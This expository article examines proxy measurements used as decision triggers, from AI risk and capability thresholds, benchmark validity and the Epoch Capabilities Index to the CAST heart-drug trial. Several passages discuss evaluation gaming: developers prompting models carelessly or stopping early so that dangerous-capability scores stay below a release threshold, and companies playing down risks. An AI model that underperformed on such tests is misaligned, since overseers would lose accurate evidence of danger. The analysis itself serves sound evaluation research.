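# Proxy measurements as decision triggers: validity, thresholds and resistance to gaming

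## How a measurement becomes a decision trigger

A decision trigger is a rule that requires a specific action when a measurement crosses a set threshold. For example, a doctor offers treatment above a certain blood pressure, or an AI company holds back a model that scores too high on a test of weapons knowledge. The measurement rarely matters in itself. Doctors want to prevent strokes, and they use blood pressure because they can measure it during an appointment.

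Triggers have become a common tool of AI governance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies were free to define these thresholds by the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

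### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a company fears that its next model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It writes a rule with five parts (the figures here are invented).

- Target quantity, the thing on which the decision really depends: how much the model would raise an untrained person's chance of success.
- Proxy, the measurable thing that stands in for it: the share of 200 questions about laboratory faults that the model answers correctly.
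- Measuring procedure: an outside team tests the finished model, with web search switched on and five attempts at each question.
- Threshold, the value of the proxy at which the rule says to act: 60 per cent.
- Action: the company withholds the model until it has added safeguards and outside testers have failed to get round them.

The measuring procedure can decide the outcome. With one attempt and no web search, the same model might score 52 per cent instead of 61, and the company would release it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, still includes among the open questions how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

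The target quantity is *q*, its critical level is *q\**, the score is *s* and the threshold is *t*. The trigger fires when *s* ≥ *t*. A miss occurs when *q* ≥ *q\** but *s* < *t*. For example, a model that would substantially help a weapon-maker scores only 55 per cent because its strength is in planning and the questions cover laboratory faults. A false alarm occurs when *q* < *q\** but *s* ≥ *t*, such as when a model scores 70 per cent because it met the questions during training, though it isn't much use to anyone. Where a lower value means a stronger model, as with the error rates discussed below, the inequalities for *s* are reversed. Raising *t* reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both, the company needs a proxy or a procedure that tracks the target quantity more closely near its critical level.

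### Why triggering is harder than ranking

A ranking can be correct even when the scores contain a good deal of error, but a trigger needs scores that are accurate near its threshold. If the weapons test scores every model five points too low, the order of the models stays the same. The trigger, however, fails to fire for every model whose correct score is between 60 and 65 per cent. A ten-point error on a model that scores 20 per cent changes no decision.

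A strong correlation between test scores and danger across many models is a common but weak reassurance that the test can guide a decision. The correlation may be strong across a hundred models because the tiny ones fail everything and the largest pass most things. The same test may hardly separate dangerous models from harmless ones among the dozen that score between 55 and 65, which are the models the company has to decide about.

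When a score triggers an action, someone has a reason to push the score up or down, depending on what the action is. A private ranking lacks this difficulty. A developer has reason to train for a published coding test and to report the setting in which its model scores best, because a high score wins customers. On the weapons test, a high score delays a release, so the same developer has reason to prompt the model carelessly, allow few attempts and stop early. This can happen without cheating, because a tester who hopes for a low score may not try hard to get a higher one.

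When a high score brings duties or a pause, there is likely to be pressure to score low, which produces misses. There is pressure to score high when a high score brings money or permission. A single benchmark can create both pressures if a company advertises its result and a regulator attaches a duty to it. The two pressures need not cancel out, because the company can advertise one configuration of the model and submit another for the official test.

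### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Economists met the problem when trying to control the money supply. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated what became Goodhart's law in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. As worded in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, the law is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

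Goodhart had helped to estimate the regularity he had in mind. His memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) says the Bank assigned him to study the demand for money, meaning the relation between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, both for narrow money and for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971, since interest rates alone now seemed enough to limit the growth of money. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied, and its estimated relation broke down, while the one for narrow money held. Similar relations failed in most developed countries at the time, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

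Critics blamed lax policy for the British episode. Goodhart thought that much of it came from the change of regime. Banks, now free to compete, offered such high deposit rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Either way, the evidence was a pattern across a few turbulent years, and he describes the law as a jocular footnote. The unsigned blog page *Goodhart's law* (2018) adds that authorities that have set a target also want to report success, and may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. The page reads as Goodhart's own later account, although its origin is unclear.

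Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, made a broader claim in the same decade. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In a schooling experiment in Texarkana, firms whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions from the final test. Campbell also passed on rumours that some programmes kept scores low on the September test, before teaching began, so that the gain by June would look larger.

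Campbell's police example shows how a measure can distort the activity itself. Some American police departments were under pressure over the share of crimes they solved, and a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, apparently often ones he had not committed. These confessions raised the share of crimes counted as solved but made justice worse. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Goodhart's sentence doesn't cover distortion of the activity, the second half of Campbell's law, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) observe in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that people often treat the two laws as variants of each other.

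The version most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper by the anthropologist Strathern (1997) on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hoskin (1996) had already put it almost the same way in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less an examiner or an employer can learn from it about the individual student.

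Goodhart wrote that a relation between two quantities tends to collapse under control, whereas Strathern wrote about the measure alone and left out "tend". Goodhart's version is more exact for a trigger, because a central bank can still count broad money correctly after the count has stopped predicting inflation, and a regulator can verify a model's score accurately after the score has stopped indicating how dangerous the model is. Neither version gives the size or speed of the failure, which in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formal treatment depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed.

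### The chain of AI proxies

In its shortest form, which Koessler and colleagues set out, the chain of proxies for AI has two links: training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities are a proxy for risk. Two further measurements fit between compute and direct tests of capability. From the easiest to measure to the closest to harm, the order is roughly this:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetical operations spent on training a model. The EU's AI Act uses a line of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk.
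- Pretraining loss is the average error of a base model, one that has had no further training, in predicting the next piece of text. Developers use it to forecast what a larger training run will yield.
- Benchmark scores are results on fixed sets of questions or problems. Developers use them as one part of the evidence on what a model can do.
- Task-based capability tests have the model attempt the worrying work itself, or a close imitation of it. OpenAI uses tests of dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.
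- Risk estimates state how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Their established use is outside AI: American aviation guidance holds failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

Each link can fail separately. As algorithms improve, the same compute yields more capability, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a more capable model than it did when it was set. Capability leads to harm only if people with bad intentions have access to the model and the skill to use it, and society's defences fail. Measures earlier in the chain are also generally available sooner. A developer can forecast training compute before the run begins, when stopping loses little, whereas a good capability test needs a model that already exists.

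### Which proxy for which action

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that the strength of the action should match the quality of the proxy. They call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to select models for closer scrutiny and some precautions. Capability thresholds should be the main trigger for further safety measures, including a pause. Risk thresholds would be ideal in principle, but risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

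Koessler and colleagues want companies to write down risk thresholds so that they have a reason for where they set their capability thresholds. A company first chooses an acceptable level of risk, such as a limit on the added yearly probability of a biological attack. Analysts then trace the steps from a model's capabilities to that harm and look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies that skip this exercise tend to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster, not how likely it is to do so, which can make their thresholds too strict. Measuring risk in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company set its capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons at the same level of risk.

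The main argument against relying on risk estimates is that there is little record of past AI incidents from which to calculate them. Companies know their models while governments know more about attackers, so neither has all the information needed. The estimates are also easy to manipulate. A company that may release its model only if the estimated risk is low has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate, and the method is subjective enough to allow it. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and splitting the estimate, so that one person judges how likely an attacker is to acquire a pathogen and another judges how likely the attacker is to release it. An assessor who sees only one step has a harder time manipulating the total. Capability thresholds that delay a release create the same incentive to produce low test scores, so their preference for capability tests depends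 on the tests being harder to manipulate than risk estimates.

The Frontier Model Forum reaches nearly the same division of labour, and calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute and risk. This is weak confirmation, since its brief cites Koessler and colleagues for its account of risk thresholds and the Forum represents companies that the thresholds would bind. According to the brief, a compute threshold may exclude smaller models with harmful capabilities and may burden evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. False alarms take up some testing time, but misses are worse in a filter than elsewhere, because a missed model may never reach the capability test that would have caught it. The brief also describes thresholds defined by outcomes, an approach it credits to Meta. The developer names an intolerable result and the scenarios that lead to it, then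 tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of them.

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited a wider group of 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts. In the autumn of 2024, 166 of them rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (mean 1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under them (1.44). They also agreed that compute should not by itself determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and firmly rejected leaving the thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43).

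No statement divided the experts more than the one on whether compute thresholds should exist, which had a mean score of only 0.28. Respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute even to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the rest were in favour (0.79). The experts were also divided over whether to use capability thresholds to decide when to pause development (0.50), and their mean score for a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold was zero.

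These figures call for some caution. About a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so the comparison between sectors rests on few people. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that asking about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and Jonas Schuett co-wrote the 2024 paper whose definitions the survey adopted. Even so, respondents agreed, at 1.21, that the limits of existing model evaluations make capability thresholds, the trigger preferred in that paper, hard to set and to evaluate. Those outside the private sector agreed about twice as strongly as those inside it.

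## Checking that the proxy tracks the target quantity

Psychologists often have to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. They use the term "construct validity" for how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of what the testers say it measures. A score can be valid enough for one use but not for another.

To check a proxy, the person setting the trigger first writes down the claim that the score must support and defines the target quantity. They then gather evidence on whether the tasks cover the target (content), whether the score agrees with other measures of the target (convergence), whether it differs from measures of other things (discrimination) and whether it predicts what happens in use (prediction). *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) sets out the same kinds of evidence for tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry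 out tasks through software on a user's behalf.

### The claim and the definition

Suppose a model in the invented weapons example answers 122 of the 200 questions correctly, or 61 per cent. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from measurement research between data, claim and warrant. The 122 correct answers are the data. The claim is that the model would raise an untrained person's chance of making a weapon above the critical level. The warrant is the reason to think that a model able to answer questions about laboratory faults can also give that person useful help. Stewart and colleagues consider the warrant the fragile part. The claim should also state which models it covers, which tools they have and whom they are helping, because a score may be informative about chatbots but not about agents.

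Testers need to define the target quantity before they write questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues in which testers start from a background concept, a broad idea that different people understand differently. They narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition for one purpose, and only then build a test to fit. For example, "ability to help build a weapon" is a background concept. A systematised version might be how much the help increases the share of untrained people who complete five named laboratory steps within a month. Writing this definition out makes it easy to see that it omits help with planning and buying materials.

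Without this check, two teams can both say they are testing reasoning and get different results, though neither has made a mistake. *Measuring what matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Branford and Kraft report that more than half of these used a contested definition of what they measured or none, and slightly under half gave no argument or evidence that they measured the right thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) adds that only 16 per cent of the reviewed articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test of 200 questions, a score near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance can decide whether a trigger fires. The review could count only what the articles reported, so some benchmarks published without evidence of validity may be sound, but a regulator who adopts one still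 has to validate it.

### Content

A test lacks content validity when it covers only the easily scored part of the target quantity. One way to check is to list the steps that lead to the harm and mark those that the tasks test. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6 per cent concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent concerned reliable performance. No question tested the ability to evade human oversight, to self-replicate or to develop AI autonomously. The analysis covered public benchmarks, and developers may have private tests of these abilities that outsiders cannot check.

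Poorly designed tasks can also let a model pass without the ability they are meant to test. Caban describes a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. Agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks in one airline-booking set.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. It classes 170 as tests for known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as familiar tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate. Only seven deal with neglected weaknesses of machine learning or failures that nobody had foreseen. In 143 benchmarks, the model responds to a single message, although someone who wants to misuse it can keep trying. A pass rate is the main or only result in 166, so a rude remark and a usable recipe for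 poison may each count as one failure. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

A safety benchmark has been called a proxy of a proxy because its designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts, then reduce the model's responses to a number. Either step can break the connection between the score and harm. Halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm users experience, because nobody has established how the two are related.

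Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones. Hateful requests are also more common, so despite the similar refusal rates, the estimates are about one unrefused self-harm request and seven unrefused hateful ones per 100,000 queries. These two estimates follow from the paper's inputs, but the other two in its table do not. The method also assumes that the model refuses real harmful requests as often as it refuses the test requests.

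### Convergence and discrimination

Two tests that measure the same thing should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should agree more than those of tests that measure different things. Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, devised the classic form of this check with Donald Fiske in 1959. Researchers measure each of several traits, such as shyness and honesty, by several methods, such as questionnaires and observation. The two measures of shyness should agree more closely than the two questionnaires do. If the questionnaires agree more closely, the scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

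Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the check to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and refusal. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four whose results depended on how models formatted their answers, then compared the models' rankings on the other 48.

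Capability benchmarks that tested the same concept ranked models similarly, but they mostly failed to distinguish that concept from others. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as with rankings on other reasoning tests. For safety benchmarks, many correlations between tests of the same concept, such as refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content, were close to zero or negative.

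An analysis of individual answers supported the same conclusion. Desai and colleagues predicted answers they had held back, once by assuming that a single trait explained a model's results on two benchmarks and once by assuming a separate trait for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate traits improved the score by only 0.012 for capability benchmarks of the same concept, and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks of the same concept. The gain was largest, at 0.062, between tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal, meaning the rejection of harmless requests. By this check, the over-refusal tests measure something different from the refusal tests, as their designers intended.

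Benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a language model, tended to rank models alike, and format often mattered more than the concept being tested. In a joint analysis, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers grouped formats only by whether a language model marked the test, sharing a concept no longer predicted any extra agreement.

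BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias, seems to measure something other than bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a commercial model, so a developer could improve its published bias figure just by making the model reason better.

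Given these results, agreement between two capability tests is weak evidence that either one measures a dangerous capability, since almost any two capability tests would agree. A company with a weapons test should also show that the test distinguishes between models of similar general ability. If it can't, a general score would work as well and cost less, and neither would reveal a model with unusual skill in biology.

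Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks into concepts themselves and did not remove the influence of general ability before comparing the benchmarks. They also warn that safety tests may agree weakly because the concept they measure has several distinct parts, rather than because the tests are flawed. In that case, it would still be a mistake to base a trigger on one such test as though it covered the whole concept. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

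### When one score mixes several behaviours

Stewart and colleagues chose a safety concept that seemed likely to be a single thing, a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests, which they call harmful refusal. Four datasets in HELM Safety, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, seemed to measure it. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates between 92 and 94 per cent, so the scores could no longer be used to distinguish the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67 per cent across 81 models and 398 usable items.

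To see whether one tendency could explain the HarmBench results, they used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In a common version, the probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

P(pass) = σ(*aⱼ*(*θᵢ* − *bⱼ*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *θᵢ* is the model's ability, *bⱼ* is the item's difficulty, and *aⱼ* is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of passing. Other versions give each model several abilities, but if harmful refusal is a single trait, one ability should predict held-out results about as well.

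The best model with a single ability predicted clearly worse than one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The single-ability model had a log-loss, a standard measure of prediction error, of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the model with three abilities. The copyright ability differed most from the other two, probably because reproducing a text depends mostly on having memorised it. Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but the gap was small (0.278 against 0.293).

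Because the score combines different kinds of items, it can hide the failures a trigger is meant to detect. Of the 398 items, 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that complied with all 56 and refused everything else would score 86 per cent, well above the average, and would not trigger a rule requiring extra safeguards below 80 per cent.

The single score also produced apparent differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately within each of the three types of request, the groups differed on only one. The developers' models may still differ in other ways, because the comparison involved only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and models from one developer have much in common. Two language models judged the responses, and a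 response passed only if both gave it a perfect mark, so HarmBench's original scoring method might give different results.

### Prediction

Few safety benchmarks have evidence that their scores predict anything outside the test. Yu and colleagues single out MEDFAIR as an exception because it links fairness measures to established measures of clinical performance.

Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, but this proxy can fail to predict how agents perform with real people. Caban describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the simulator. The simulations also underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Because the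 error changes direction with difficulty, moving a threshold by a fixed number of points cannot correct it.

Researchers cannot wait for enough attacks to check whether dangerous-capability scores predicted them. The nearest substitute is an experiment in which untrained people attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with a model's help and some without. Researchers can then check whether models with higher scores help more. This experiment intervenes instead of only observing, and in medicine such experiments have sometimes overturned conclusions drawn from correlations.

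### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark is informative only over a limited range of capability. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had lost much of their power to separate the best models. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off for a designer with 1,000 questions. If all the questions have the same difficulty, the benchmark detects small differences near that level and little elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, it measures a wider range with more noise. A trigger with a fixed threshold usually needs questions concentrated near that threshold, whereas tracking progress over several years requires a wide range of difficulty.

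Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets a wide range by joining benchmarks together statistically. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, between 0 and 1, is

performance(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α_b*[*C_m* − *D_b*]).

*C_m* is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score. *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α_b* is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.2, a model with capability 140 would score 50 per cent, one at 150 would score 88 per cent and one at 160 would score 98 per cent. Equal steps in capability therefore produce smaller gains near the top of the benchmark.

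A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of results with many gaps. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-7B scored 17 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and GPT-5 scored 87 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. The two models can be compared through others such as GPT-4, which scored 92 per cent on the school problems and 1 per cent on the competition ones. Because GPT-4 is near the top of one benchmark and the bottom of the other, it alone would give only a rough estimate of their difference in difficulty, so the calculation relies on many such overlaps. These figures come from an edition that used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks, and its newest listed models date from September 2025.

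Unlike a single benchmark, the index can still measure progress after one test becomes too easy, and it can compare models that never took the same test. It also reduces the effect of any one flawed or leaked benchmark. Epoch AI runs some evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of developers publishing only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can still optimise for the benchmarks and so raise a model's score above its real capability.

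The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is hard to use as a trigger for two reasons. Epoch AI notes that models strong in only one field may get a low ECI, so a specialised biology model could be dangerous and still score far below a general threshold. Scores can also change after publication, because the index estimates all scores jointly and each new result affects even models with no new data. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it may revise those reference points. A rule that fires at 150 would therefore have to name an edition of the index or define its threshold by reference to a particular model.

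### Whether the index's intervals mean anything

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The main objection is that the equal spacing comes from the choice of curve and not from the data. Suppose we define a new index *K* = e^(*C*/10), where *C* is the ECI score, and replace *C* with 10 ln *K* in the formula. The new version predicts the same benchmark scores and ranks the models in the same order, but an ECI rise from 140 to 150 is about 55 times as large on *K* as one from 100 to 110. Since the predictions are identical, no benchmark result could show which index has the right spacing.

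Michell (2004) had raised a more general form of the objection against psychology, arguing that mainstream psychometricians, including those who used item response models, had neglected to test whether psychological attributes are quantities.

The formula could also distort trends. It gives every benchmark the same shape of curve, with only the position and slope varying, and there is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all follow it. Designers also tend to write new benchmarks around the models available at the time. If newer tests separate models more sharply in ways the formula does not capture, progress could appear to accelerate when only the tests had changed.

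Epoch AI concedes that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves and that other important quantities need not rise in step with the index. It also reports that, when the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. This comparison gives the five-point interval some practical meaning, but the correspondence may not last.

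Researchers could partly test how the curve affects the trend by refitting the index with differently shaped curves and checking whether an acceleration remains. If it disappeared, the apparent acceleration would depend on an arbitrary choice. If it remained under every reasonable curve, the objection would matter much less in practice, although the deeper question about units would still be open.

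The objection matters little for a fixed threshold, because changing the spacing moves the threshold and the models together, so the same models stay above it. It is serious for a rule about pace, because a claim that progress has doubled in speed compares intervals, and the *K* index would give a different answer from the ECI. Epoch AI found that it could detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months in simulated data with a single sudden change of pace, but it notes that real accelerations might be more gradual.

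### Three measures of automated AI research

Measures also diverge on how far AI has automated AI research, which several companies watch. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company described in September 2026, estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude under human supervision rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Despite both increases, Anthropic has found no sustained twofold speed-up.

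All three findings can be correct. Suppose that writing code takes 30 per cent of a research project's time, and that Claude does four-fifths of the coding instantly. The project still takes 76 per cent of its original time, which makes it about 1.3 times as fast. People still have to choose problems and check results, and experiments still have to run. The code share may also include code that nobody would have written by hand.

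A trigger set at half of all code would already have fired, but one set at a doubling of speed would not have. The choice between them depends on the target quantity. The share of work that Claude leads is the closest of the three measures if the worry is that people are losing control over the direction of research, while speed is closer if the worry is that progress will move faster than safety work. All three figures come from Anthropic, the company whose conduct a trigger would restrict, and it used its own models to produce the ratings behind the index.

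### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves out

Suppose a proxy passes these checks and has a correlation of 0.9 with the target quantity, and the two follow a joint normal distribution, which is the bell curve extended to two variables. The critical level marks the top 5 per cent of target values, and the threshold marks the top 5 per cent of proxy scores. We can then calculate the share of misses in four steps.

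1. Put *q* and *s* on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top 5 per cent then begins at 1.645 for each.
2. For models with a given *q*, the scores have a mean of 0.9*q* and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.436. A model exactly at the critical level has an expected score of 1.48 and falls short of the threshold 65 per cent of the time. At *q* = 2 the chance of a miss is 36 per cent, and at *q* = 2.5 it is 8 per cent.
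3. Average over all models above the critical level, giving each value of *q* its weight in the bell curve. With φ for the normal density and Φ for its cumulative probability, the chance that a model is over both lines is ∫ φ(*q*) Φ((0.9*q* − 1.645)/0.436) d*q* from 1.645 upwards, which is about 0.0319.
4. Divide by the 0.05 of models that are over the critical level. The trigger catches 63.7 per cent of them and misses 36.3 per cent.

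Among 10,000 models, 500 would be over the critical level. The trigger would catch 319 of them, miss 181 and also raise 181 false alarms. It would miss so many because most models over the critical level are only just over it, so a small error in the score can change the result. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the trigger would miss about 12 per cent of the models over the level. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 instead would cut the misses to about 5 per cent, but the trigger would then fire for nearly 1,600 models, about 1,100 of them false alarms.

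Chaining proxies weakens the correlation with the target. If compute has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability has the same correlation with risk, and compute is related to risk only through capability, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.81. With both thresholds again set at the top 5 per cent, the compute threshold would miss about 49 per cent of the cases above the risk threshold.

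The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include. If the target quantity's standard deviation in the chosen group is a third of that in the full set, and the errors in the scores stay the same size, the correlation falls from 0.9 to about 0.57.

Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and the calculation leaves out contaminated or inflated scores and any attempt to influence the result. Anyone relying on the trigger should therefore check how often the proxy misses cases among models close to the critical level. This requires an independent measure of the target quantity, such as an experiment with human participants, for at least some of those models. Without one, a trigger based on a proxy with a reported correlation of 0.9 could still be missing more than a third of the models it was meant to catch.

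## Surrogate endpoints in medicine as a test for proxies

In a drug trial, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Regulators may approve a drug because it lowers blood pressure or shrinks tumours, before they know whether patients live longer. In this case the surrogate is the proxy, survival is the target quantity, and approval is the action that the proxy triggers.

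Researchers use surrogates when the real outcome is expensive to measure, takes years to appear or is so rare that a trial would need thousands of patients. They can check a surrogate more directly than AI evaluators can check a benchmark, by randomly assigning people to a treatment and later counting deaths.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which a ventricle, one of the two main pumping chambers, contracts too early. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes the reasoning of the time, which was that extra beats reduce the blood supply and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and usually fatal rhythm. Arrhythmia was also associated with an almost fourfold increase in heart-related deaths, according to *Statistical Evaluation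 of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014).

Encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, were already on sale in the United States for dangerous or troublesome arrhythmias. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that doctors also used them widely against benign extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

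The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra beats in heart-attack survivors saved lives. The patients had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. They first took one or more of three drugs openly. According to the institute's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, only patients who tolerated a drug that cut their extra beats by at least 80 per cent, and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90 per cent, went on to the main trial. Everyone in the main trial had therefore already improved on the proxy. Researchers then randomly assigned each of them to an active drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached this stage, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

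In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths against 26, which divide by cause like this:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
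| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The third drug, moricizine, continued in a second trial, which also ended early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment.

The proxy improved because the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but the target quantity got worse. Non-fatal events, such as new heart attacks, were equally common in both groups. This suggests that the drugs made such events more lethal rather than more frequent, but the investigators could not explain how. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, links the excess deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply.

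Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40 per cent fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, and about a third fewer after adjustment for age, heart function and other differences. Without a placebo group, a doctor could easily have concluded that suppression saved lives. Easy suppression probably indicated that the patient was at lower risk to begin with.

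A small trial of another drug, lorcainide, had a similar result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, against 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients who could still be measured in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers called lorcainide an effective anti-arrhythmic drug and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

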